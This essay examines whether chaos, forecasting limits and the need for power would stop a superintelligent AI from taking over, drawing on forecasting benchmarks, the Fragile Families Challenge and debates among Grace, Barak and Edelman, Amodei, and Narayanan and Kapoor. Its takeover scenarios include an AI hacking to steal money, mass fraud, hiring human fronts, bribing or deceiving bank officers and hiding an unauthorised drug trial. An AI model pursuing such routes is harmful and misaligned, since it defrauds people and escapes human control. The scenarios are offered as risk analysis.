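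Wolpert's second theorem shows that two devices can't both be guaranteed to predict each other if their questions can be set independently. Suppose Bob has to say whether Alice will answer yes, and Alice has to say whether Bob will answer no. If Bob is right, their answers are the same, but if Alice is right, their answers differ, so at least one of them must be wrong.

These theorems rule out a perfect predictor inside the universe it predicts, but they are much less of an obstacle to a very good one. A system that failed only on questions about its own answers could still forecast every election and war that it had no part in. The second theorem also allows one-sided prediction, in which Alice can always predict Bob but he cannot predict her. Wolpert had already proved in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) that a universe can contain at most one device of the most powerful kind he defines,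 an analogue of a universal computer. These results don't rule out a single AI that predicts everybody else better than they predict it.

### Predicting someone who is predicting you

People, unlike the weather, can change their behavior to thwart a forecaster. Suppose a captain must choose between two routes each night, and a raider with one ship tries to guess which he will take. If the captain always picks the route that seems better, a clever raider will learn to catch him. If he tosses a coin instead, even a superintelligent raider will catch him only half the time.

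Randomness protects people only from an opponent's forecasts, not from greater resources or live data. A raider with a second ship can wait on both routes, and a raider who can see the captain's ship after the coin toss does not need to predict anything. Even against forecasts, randomness halves the captain's losses at best, and he needs a real coin because people who try to act randomly tend to fall into patterns.

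In markets, many people try to predict each other at once. Suppose a share rises by 2 percent every Friday. Traders who notice will buy it on Thursday, which pushes up Thursday's price until the Friday rise disappears. AI Impacts calls such markets "anti-inductive", because a pattern tends to vanish once people start to profit from it.

Chaos limits every forecaster, but how hard a market is to predict depends on who else is trying to predict it. If a superintelligence were the first to find a pattern in prices, it could profit from it until others noticed. Its own trades would also move the price, which would limit its profit from any one pattern. If several equally capable AIs were trading, each would face rivals that had found the same patterns.

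### How well can anyone forecast a life?

The Fragile Families Challenge is the best-known attempt to measure how predictable individual lives are (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). The organisers gave 160 teams data from a long-running study of 4,242 American families, with almost 13,000 variables covering each child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, how hard the family found it to pay for necessities, and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for half the families to train their models on, and graded the predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld.

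The organisers scored entries by R², which is 0 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for predicting perfectly. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means that the typical error is 11 percent smaller than if one guessed the average every time. A simple statistical formula with four inputs did almost as well as the best entries.

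Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* and distinguished two reasons the predictions failed. Some of the error would remain for any forecaster with the same data, because something important was not recorded or happened after the last survey. The rest arises because a model has too few examples to learn from or learns the wrong patterns from them. A more intelligent forecaster could reduce only the second kind of error, while a system with more data could reduce both.

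Richer data does seem to help. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens and colleagues (2024) trained a model on detailed health, work and income records from Danish registers that cover about 6 million people. The model predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. It was right about 78 percent of the time in a test group in which half had died, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. This result does not overturn the earlier one, because death is a different kind of outcome from grades or eviction and depends heavily on age and illness.

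The Fragile Families teams also faced a harder problem than most planners do, because they had to forecast six years ahead from a fixed set of files and couldn't see what happened next. A teacher who wants a pupil to pass an exam can check his marks every month and give him extra lessons when they fall, without needing to know his grades six years in advance.

### Predictable averages and safer routes

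A planner often needs only the average, even when individual outcomes can't be predicted. Suppose a message persuades 3 percent of the people who read it. Nobody can predict whether it will persuade a particular reader. But if a million people read it and decide independently, it will persuade about 30,000 of them, typically give or take 170.

Such averages are reliable only while the underlying rate stays the same. If a scandal makes everyone more suspicious and the rate falls to 1 percent, the message will persuade about 10,000 people, and sending it to more people would not have improved the estimate of the rate. Some chaotic systems have the same problem because their long-run averages also change unpredictably.

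Even without a reliable average, forecasters can often measure how uncertain they are. Weather services typically run 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. The further apart the forecasts spread, the less predictable the weather is. According to Palmer, relief agencies now set a threshold in advance and send food and medicine before a disaster happens if its forecast probability exceeds that threshold. Like the dam operator, they can act well without knowing what will happen.

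Planners can also avoid the chaotic parts of a problem. Heninger acknowledges that skilled pinball players do this by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at a high-scoring ramp that returns it to the flipper. The ball rarely goes near the disks, so the limit of 12 bounces hardly affects their scores. Critics of his essay object that this undermines its main conclusion, because the calculation limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the ball's path, but not how high a player can score. They add that a player who cared only about the score might bring a magnet, or open the machine and change the number on the display.

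The broadest objection to the argument from chaos is that if planning required long forecasts of chaotic systems, people could not plan either. Yet airlines sell tickets for flights eleven months away without knowing what the weather will be, and engineers have landed people on the moon. Anyone claiming that chaos would stop a superintelligence from going far beyond humans would have to show that people have already found most of the regularities that make planning possible. Nobody has shown this, and the continuing progress of science suggests otherwise.

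Heninger and Johnson accept much of this. They write that intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems, and they doubt Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's conclusion that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. They also say that engineers can sometimes remove chaos from a system or make it irrelevant. The dispute is therefore mostly about how many important tasks have a low limit on performance, which we can't infer from pinball.

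### Steering what nobody can forecast

Feedback changes the problem more than any improvement in forecasting does. Suppose a player installs a camera above Heninger's board and magnets beneath it. After every bounce, she measures how far the ball has strayed from her intended path and pushes it back to within 0.1 mm of it. For simplicity, this example treats errors in position and direction as a single distance.

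By the next bounce, the error has grown fivefold to 0.5 mm, and she corrects it back to 0.1 mm. The error never exceeds 0.5 mm, however long the game lasts. Her equipment is a million times less precise than the atom-sized measurement whose predictions failed after 12 bounces. She can also predict where the ball will be at the thousandth bounce, because she will steer it to a place she has chosen.

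She can trade speed for precision. The table gives the largest error she can leave after each correction and still keep the ball within 2 cm of its path.

| How often she corrects the ball | Largest error she can leave |
|---|---|
| Every bounce | 4 mm |
| Every 2 bounces | 0.8 mm |
| Every 4 bounces | 0.03 mm |
| Every 8 bounces | 0.00005 mm |
| Every 12 bounces | Less than the width of an atom |

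For the error to shrink over time, each push must also remove more than four-fifths of it, because whatever remains grows fivefold before the next push.

Suppose the camera fails just after a correction. The error grows fivefold at each bounce, from 0.1 mm to 62.5 mm at the fourth, when she loses the ball. Her thousand earlier corrections do not help, because they had no lasting effect on how the ball behaves. Control of a chaotic system usually ends soon after the measurements and corrections stop.

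Engineers use the same method on real chaotic systems. In experimental fusion reactors, magnets correct the position of a turbulent plasma many times a second, and without those corrections it would escape almost at once. According to AI Impacts, the controller of a chaotic system must be able to push on whatever the chaos amplifies, and must do so faster than the errors grow. Controlling the weather would require daily adjustments. If the uncertainty in a brain starts with its atoms, complete control would require atom-sized pushes inside the skull more than once a second.

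Most steering requires far less than complete control. A manager does not control her employees' thoughts, but she can check every week whether they have finished a task and change their instructions if they haven't. An AI that could read their messages would be able to do this every minute. People could still resist by cutting off its information, refusing its instructions or acting at random, and any of these would make its plans go off course sooner.

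### Which plans chaos rules out

Heninger and Johnson describe a story told among people who worry about AI. A superintelligence locked in a computer says something to its operator that makes him use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with factories that build microscopic weapons. They call such a plan ridiculous, because somewhere in the chain a small uncertainty would grow until the outcome could not be predicted. The pinball calculation supports them. A plan fails if it depends on a long series of particular events in a chaotic system and cannot be corrected along the way.

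The same objection rules out a plan that needs a storm on a specific day next year. It also rules out a plan that needs a particular stranger to have an exact thought a month from now, if the conjecture about the brain is right. Greater intelligence would not make such plans reliable, although an AI might try many of them at once and benefit from the few that happened to work.

A plan can work without long-range forecasts if its maker can observe the results and correct them, as when an AI runs a company or builds a political movement over several years. A plan can also work if it needs only a reliable average, as when an AI sends a fraudulent message to millions of people. Breaking into computers depends even less on long-range forecasts, because engineers design digital circuits to cancel small errors at every step. The designer of a machine or drug that works under a wide range of conditions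 doesn't need to predict which of them will occur.

A powerful system could also make its surroundings easier to predict. AI Impacts suggests that any planner has a reason to reduce chaos, and compares this with the political scientist James C. Scott's observation that planned forests, farms and cities tend to be simpler than unplanned ones. A forester can estimate next decade's timber more easily for a single species planted in straight rows than for a wild wood. An AI with enough control over an economy could similarly replace many independent suppliers with a few whose behaviour it already directed.

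## How far would greater intelligence extend the power to plan and act?

Chaos limits every planner, so it does not decide who wins a contest between planners. Step 4 of the argument is that a superintelligence would plan and act better than the people who oppose it. How much better depends on each task's room for improvement, and *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) compares tasks on that basis. Forks, for example, may already be 95 percent as good as they can be, in which case no designer could make one twice as good. The room for improvement is probably large in tasks that people do by clumsy methods, such as multiplying long numbers in their heads, and in tasks where thinking is the slowest part.

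Contests are harder to classify, because a superintelligence could have a large advantage only as long as its opponents lacked comparable help. A superhuman prosecutor might win every case against a human defence lawyer, but if both sides hire superhuman lawyers, the verdicts may be much the same as today.

### Speed and numbers

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, which could work separately or together. At 100 times human speed, each copy could do almost two years of human thinking in a week.

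The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years. Assuming three years, that is 300,000 person-years of work, which a million copies of an AI working at ten times human speed could match in eleven days. The bomb would take longer than that, though, because most of the project's workers were building and running the factories that made its uranium and plutonium.

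Grace uses the same project to argue that a single AI slightly smarter than any human would not overwhelm humanity. The mathematician John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of his century, joined the project, but his help did not make the work quick. She concludes that the total amount of thinking matters more than the intelligence of any one system. All the AI in the world probably couldn't take over if it added up to slightly more than one von Neumann, but it probably could if it added up to a million human civilisations.

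If one copy of an AI model misunderstands something, the other copies probably misunderstand it too. A vote among a million copies may therefore correct fewer errors than a vote among a thousand people with different backgrounds.

Bostrom's six superpowers describe what so much thinking might achieve:

- intelligence amplification, which means improving AI systems, including itself
- strategizing, which means planning for distant goals
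- social manipulation
- hacking
- technology research
- economic productivity

An AI might need only one of these abilities at first, because each can help it obtain the others. For example, an AI that is good at hacking could steal money and spend it on research.

### What research on human experts suggests

Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), examines how human experts make decisions and how much an AI could improve on them. Experts seldom compare all their options. Pattern recognition lets a firefighter identify a typical garage fire and know at once what to do. When he has to rescue someone from an awkward spot, he uses mental simulation, imagining different ways to attach the harness and rejecting those that would hurt the person.

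According to the psychologist Gary Klein, people's mental simulations usually include about three causes and six steps. One professor used inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to forecast fairly accurately how Poland's economy would change after socialism. His main mistake was to expect unemployment to rise faster than it did, because he thought the government would close unproductive factories sooner.

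A computer model can include thousands of variables, and its user can add another, such as the government's caution, and run it again. Sotala acknowledges that a simulation able to combine many kinds of knowledge would need far more computing power than ordinary models. Adding variables also doesn't guarantee a better forecast, because each needs a realistic value. But at least some people forecast less accurately than is possible. In one forecasting tournament, the best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead.

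Pattern recognition improves with practice only in fields with stable patterns and prompt feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters become good at their jobs, while intelligence analysts and stockbrokers mostly don't. Analysts, for example, often never find out whether they were right. However, one forecaster may be able to predict what another can't. Weather forecasting was largely guesswork until meteorologists understood the atmosphere better, and simple software can already judge people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends can. Sotala therefore expects AI to find patterns in some fields where people see none.

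He also thinks an AI could learn much of this without waiting for the world to respond. AlphaGo became one of the best Go players by studying records of human games and playing against itself. An AI could study social behaviour in a similar way, from the enormous number of conversations on the internet. But nobody can simulate people perfectly, the way AlphaGo could simulate Go. Records of conversations also have the same problem as the ferry records. They show which replies tend to follow which messages, but not always what a new message would cause.

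Sotala thinks it would be a strange coincidence if people were already near the limit of useful intelligence, because the size of the human brain depends on things like the width of the birth canal and how much food the body can spare. In his newsletter Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who disagrees. Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, where further work hardly improves a ball that is already nearly round. He accepts that clever people have not quite reached this point. Even if he is right about reasoning, an AI could have a large advantage in speed and memory.

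Sotala agrees that no AI could make a single plan that covers every possibility. He thinks it could win by responding better to each new situation, as a good chess player does against a novice. He considers it plausible that an AI could come to dominate the world within days or weeks, but his evidence is mostly that he found no reason it must take longer. He leaves open how much the defenders' own AI tools would help them.

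### How would software act on the world?

An AI has no body with which to carry out its plans, but Amodei points out that it could do whatever a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials, giving people instructions and operating laboratory equipment.

| Means | What an AI could use it for | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Writing software, breaking into computers, running more copies of itself | Security updates, networks with no outside connection, a shortage of computers to run on |
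| Money | Trading, paying suppliers, buying services | Identity checks, the need for a legal account holder, prices that move against large orders |
| Persuasion | Talking to millions of people at once | How fast people read and listen, distrust, friends who disagree |
| Hired people | Carrying parcels, signing documents, running experiments | Recruitment, mistakes, the chance that somebody refuses or calls the police |
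| Machines | Operating robots, vehicles and laboratories, or designing new ones | Too few robots, late parts, the months or years it takes to build a factory |

Most plans need several of these, and the slowest one limits how fast the plan can proceed. Suppose an AI wants to make drones. It could design one overnight and register a company within days, perhaps using a person it has hired as the director. Raising the money might take weeks, and building a factory a year or more. Buying an existing factory, or breaking into the computers that control one, would be much quicker. An AI that wanted to act quickly would therefore look for things that people have already built.

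### Is intelligence worth less in long plans?

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), expect AI to surpass people at programming, hacking and parts of science, but doubt it will be much better than people at strategy. They distinguish short-term goals from long-term ones. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal because engineers can check the design before anyone builds it. With a long-term goal, such as raising a country's income over a generation, nobody can be sure the strategy works until the country has tried it.

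Barak and Edelman expect the advantage of greater intelligence to shrink as plans get longer, much as a weather model's advantage over historical averages shrinks as it forecasts further ahead. An AI engineer may therefore be far better than a human one, while an AI chief executive is only slightly better, if at all. They are especially doubtful about strategies that depend on long chains of moves and countermoves. A chess program may sacrifice its queen for reasons that would take millions of positions to explain, but a company's board is unlikely to approve a comparable sacrifice without an explanation it can follow.

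They apply the same doubts to Bostrom's list. They argue that hacking, research and economic productivity are jobs for engineers, scientists and middle managers, who do not usually run countries, and that intelligence amplification may depend more on obtaining computers than on clever programming. On social manipulation, they say that being cleverer helps little when you try to take a bone from a dog or a toy from a child. Yet adults do get dogs to the vet and children to bed, because adults control the food, the doors and the car. A cleverer AI might also get its way with people if it controlled enough of what they needed.

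If Barak and Edelman are right, an AI with long-term goals would face humans who have short-term AI to write code, find security flaws and design medicines. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. People would lose control only if AIs with long-term goals were so much more useful in several key fields that anyone without them fell far behind.

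Chess shows that a useful human partner can become superfluous. Barak and Edelman note that teams of a person and a program regularly beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. There seems to have been no major tournament for such teams since the release of AlphaZero, a much stronger program, presumably because the human no longer contributes anything. This doesn't refute Barak and Edelman, because they count winning at chess as a short-term goal.

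Tools also take time to use. Grace thinks this hardly matters for a large, one-off decision, since someone buying a house can spare a minute to find a calculator. It matters more when events move quickly. If a hacker can break into another computer every second, a security team that has to approve each response will be too late.

One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI needs to find only one elaborate strategy that works, whereas they would have to show that none does. The objection is fair to their title, which says flatly that AI won't take over the world this way. But the AI would also need to know in advance which strategy would work, or survive trying ones that fail.

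### What the Swedish test scores show

Barak and Edelman draw evidence from the cognitive tests that the Swedish army gave to young men, on which the average score is about 5.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings, thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
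| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

The leaders mostly score lower than the professionals, although they earn more. Barak and Edelman say that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would score in the top 0.1 percent, about 3 standard deviations above average. Chief executives of large firms score only 0.85 standard deviations above average.

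Doctors also fail this test, because they score only 1.2 standard deviations above average even though Barak and Edelman think medicine is one of the fields where cognitive skill matters most. The executives' scores also rise with firm size, from 5.8 to 6.7. Barak and Edelman describe the leaders' jobs as having longer horizons "across time or number of people", so their theory would suggest that intelligence matters less in larger firms.

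A more basic problem is that the averages reflect who gets each job, not how much intelligence helps people do it. Medical schools select largely by grades, while mayors need votes. Heninger and Johnson of AI Impacts suggest that executives may need other qualities, such as charisma, that trade off against intelligence.

The effect can be large even without a trade-off. If a profession takes the top 1 percent of people by test score alone, its members' scores will average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. If it takes the top 1 percent by the sum of test score and an unrelated quality such as charm, their test scores will average only 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, although each extra point of intelligence counts for just as much as before.

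Comparing the results of more and less intelligent executives at similar firms would be more informative. Barak and Edelman reply that if cleverer executives did better, firms that pay so much would presumably have hired them already. That is some evidence about people, but the tests do not measure what would happen if an executive could think 100 times faster or be in a thousand meetings at once.

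Sotala cites a study in which, even among exceptionally gifted children, those with greater ability were more likely to obtain patents. About 1 percent of the general population obtains a patent. Among children in the top 1 percent by ability, 3.8 percent of the bottom quarter and 7.5 percent of the top quarter did so, as did 19 percent of a group selected at 1 in 10,000. But inventing a product is closer to the short-term work Barak and Edelman describe, so the result is also compatible with their view.

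Heninger and Johnson accept that extra intelligence helps less where chaos is strong. They reply that the best rules of thumb are hard to find, and that people do badly at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. They think the argument shows that the AI's advantage may be smaller than expected, but not that it is close to zero.

A small advantage can still be decisive if there are enough contests. A trader who is right 52 percent of the time has an 89 percent chance of winning most of 1,000 equal and independent bets. The same advantage would help very little in a single war.

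### What has happened to reinforcement learning since 2022

Barak and Edelman also had a technical reason for doubting long-term AI. They wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error and rewards success, had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings. They also warned that the learning signal might fade exponentially as tasks became longer. For example, a system with a 90 percent chance of avoiding a fatal mistake at each step would complete a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts, so it would hardly ever receive a reward to learn from.

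The first claim was reasonable in 2022 but soon became outdated. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released in 2025, became much better at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train systems that carry out long tasks on computers. These developers avoid much of the second problem by starting with a language model that already succeeds some of the time. If the system in the example has a 99 percent chance of avoiding a fatal mistake at each step, it will complete the task in more than a third of its attempts.

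Their prediction that powerful AI would train on short-term objectives has held up better. Language models still begin by learning to predict the next word, and much of their later training uses tasks that a computer can grade quickly, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests, whereas a ten-year business strategy takes ten years to grade. But human managers also learn from shorter tasks, so an AI might become competent at long projects without training on one that lasted a decade.

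### What runs short when intelligence is plentiful?

Amodei rejects both the idea that powerful AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, who are of little use without enough planes. He then lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent AI:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and one experiment often has to finish before the next can begin.
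- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints, such as laws, the rules for clinical trials and their own reluctance to change habits.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a piece of information.

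Suppose a new drug takes four years of thinking and six years of waiting for experiments and trials. If an AI thinks s times as fast as the researchers, the total time in years is

T = 6 + 4/s

At ten times human speed, the project takes 6.4 years instead of 10. At 100 times, it takes 6.04 years, only about four months less.

But an AI could use its intelligence to shorten the waiting. If it found a way to replace some of the animal experiments with quicker tests on cells, and this cut the six years to three, the project would take just over three years. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many such obstacles over time, though not around physical laws. He gives the example of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system. Scientists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general. He thinks more and better researchers could make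 such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

One participant in a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, thinks even this is too cautious. The participant asks how anyone can be confident that most of these obstacles are unavoidable when AI could give each one far more thought than humanity has ever given any subject. This is a good reason not to treat the six years as fixed. But in any given case there may be no shortcut, and an attack or takeover plan that depended on finding one would be risky.

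Amodei's fourth obstacle also depends on the AI's goal, since he is describing an AI that respects the law and does not want to harm anyone. An AI without such scruples could test a drug on people without permission, but it would have to hide the trial from the authorities or be strong enough to ignore them.

### Does intelligence bring power?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but did not act on their own. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. They argue that what matters is how much power AI has to change its surroundings, rather than how intelligent it is. According to a summary of the paper, they point out that people today can do vastly more than their distant ancestors because of accumulated tools and knowledge rather than biological differences.

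Grace makes the same point with two imaginary people. Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water. Bob, an average American today, can order drinks from across the ocean. If Bob lost his money and his legal rights, he would be much less powerful but just as intelligent. An AI might be in this position from the start, because its owners would collect its earnings and nobody would let it own property or vote. Grace adds that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence.

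*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, if a bank requires two officers to approve every large payment, a more intelligent AI still needs both approvals. Kapoor similarly said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems gain real power only through the choices of people and institutions.

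But these choices may be easy to obtain. The bank may let an AI approve payments because its competitors already do and their customers wait less. dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, expects the profit motive and the race between the United States and China to speed up adoption. An AI might also deceive the two officers or bribe one of them. External limits protect people only if someone keeps them in place even when removing them would be profitable.

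The example of Alice and Bob doesn't settle the question either, because Bob's tools depend on thousands of years of other people's thinking. Grace herself expects AI to be better than people at absorbing what humans have written, and at coordinating. An AI would therefore start with much of the knowledge behind Bob's tools, even if it lacked his money.

Grace also asks why the usual argument for AI catastrophe would not apply to corporations. They pursue goals that often differ from the public's and do things no individual could, but they have not taken over the world. One answer is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, talk to journalists and resign. Replacing a company's staff with AI would remove this check.

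In a passage that a reader quoted in the comments on AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people to act against their own interests or at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the human forecasters work in teams with simple software.

The reader who quoted the predictions defends them with a mathematical argument. He compares forecasting people's behaviour to the halting problem because people can react to attempts to predict or manipulate them. The halting problem is to write a program that can tell whether any given program will ever stop, which has been proven impossible. But such a limit on forecasting would apply to humans too, so it gives no reason to think AI couldn't do better than they do. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that evidence has already refuted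 the predictions or soon will, and cites the history of chess as a parallel.

Even if both predictions came true, they would limit an AI's power less than one might think. Most of what an AI needs from people isn't against their interests. A courier paid a fair wage to deliver a package gains from the job, whatever the package contains. Trained persuaders and forecasters are also scarce. An AI no more persuasive than a good salesman could still hold a million conversations at once, and no organisation has ever employed a million good salesmen all following the same instructions.

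## What do present AI systems show about prediction and steering?

Since Narayanan and Kapoor made their two predictions, researchers have tested AI systems against some of the best human forecasters and debaters. They have also tested whether AI can learn the rules of an unfamiliar environment by acting in it, and whether it can pursue a goal for days or weeks. None of these systems is a superintelligence, but the results are directly relevant to steps 3 to 5 of the argument: prediction, planning against opponents, and feedback.

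### Can AI forecast as well as the best people?

Forecasting tournaments often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an 80 percent chance that a government will fall by June scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it does and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

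Like the logarithmic score, the Brier score rewards honesty, but it punishes a confident mistake less severely, by 1 point at most.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench uses Brier scores to compare AI systems with superforecasters, people who have ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions, often about one-off events, come from prediction markets and similar websites. Software generates the rest from data such as share prices and economic statistics.

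The gap between AI and superforecasters has narrowed quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes an earlier round in which the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better). The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* still put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017, about a year of AI progress, and projected that AI would catch up around November 2026. By July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

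The best of these systems, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one between them would arise by chance about 41 percent of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15 percent. The test therefore found no clear difference in accuracy between these systems and the superforecasters, but it did not prove that they are equally accurate.

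The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so they have not answered any of the same questions as the newest models. The institute adjusts the scores for each question's difficulty, but acknowledges that this comparison becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a "frozen human baseline" is not a live competitor. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services.

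Rankings also change quickly. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only computer-generated questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that three of them had fallen below the superforecasters by April. On questions from prediction markets, the best AI then scored 0.059 and the superforecasters 0.039 (lower is better). Three months later, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on those questions too. It may have been that good at forecasting, but entrants can use outside information, so a system could also do well on such questions by looking up the market's current price.

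Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a fairer comparison, in which professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average points per question by which a team of the best AI systems beat or trailed the professionals, with zero being a tie.

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
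| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from luck, but the four highest-ranked individuals that season were all human. All 274 entrants together scored −12.08, so adding more AI systems to the team didn't help.

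On 5 September 2026, an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth, had also earned 6 percent since June on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its AI disagreed with market prices. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with a rival forecasting company, compares such tournament results to exhibition matches and warns against concluding from them that AI is as good as human forecasters.

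Part of the AI's strength is in step 1, observation. *Tetlock Among the Machines* says that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take its author a week. For one question, his company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. He thinks AI's judgment is generally worse than a person's, but that judgment matters less when a forecaster can check almost every historical precedent. The same systems sometimes fail to read ordinary web pages and are sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

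All this evidence is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting, because equalling trained humans is not the same as meaningfully outperforming them.

### Leaked answers, distant events and the forecaster's own actions

A language model may have read about an event during training, so asking it to "predict" last year's election could test its memory instead of its forecasting. Searching the web creates the same problem if it turns up a page written after the event. Companies that test their systems on past questions try to prevent this by giving them only a snapshot of older data, though a single later article that slips in can spoil the test. With the snapshot, they can rerun the same question with different instructions, which nobody can do with a human who already knows the answer.

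ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid the problem by asking about events that have not happened yet. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, ForecastBench adds questions every night and regularly draws new rounds from them.

Forecasts of distant events are slow to test. A system appears on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard about ten days after it enters and on the main one after 50 days, so a new entrant's score comes from questions that resolved within weeks. Human forecasts are less accurate for events further in the future.

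There is little evidence about how well AI forecasts over longer periods. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, but the study tested only humans. Researchers would like to remove an AI's knowledge of recent decades and ask it to forecast them, since the outcomes are already known.

AI progress has also been hard to forecast, even over short periods. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Astral Codex Ten counts this forecast among their failures. A 5 percent forecast of an event that happens scores 0.90, almost the worst possible. Forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, which may work badly in a field changing so quickly.

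Planners also need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers think AI has improved since then but is still worse than top superforecasters at them.

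Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a planner in the same way the ferry records can. Voters might elect the Democrats because the economy is already weak, so a crash could be more likely after a Democratic win even if the Democrats did nothing to cause it. An AI could make a separate forecast for each combination of the election result and other possible causes, but just ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations.

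The institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the result differs. They cannot rerun real events this way, so the best forecasting results are mostly about events that the forecaster does not influence.

### Learning an unfamiliar world by acting in it

A system that can act can also learn what its actions do by trying them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of simple video games designed to test this ability. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. The player gets no instructions and has to experiment to discover the rules and what counts as winning. The foundation included a game only if at least two of ten members of the public completed it the first time they saw it.

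The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level that an AI completes, it scores

(actions by a good human player / actions by the AI)²

with a limit on the credit for beating the human. If the human needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, it scores 25 percent. If it needs 100, it scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more than earlier ones. This scoring penalises a system that tries everything until something works.

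When the foundation released the games in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50 percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent using the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness lets a model carry notes from one turn to the next, but the model has to select what to write down.

Astra also scored 99.9 percent with another harness, the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. With this harness, Astra scored 96.7 percent even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". The March scores came from models without these features, so the difference between 0.5 and 99.9 percent reflects both a better model and better memory.

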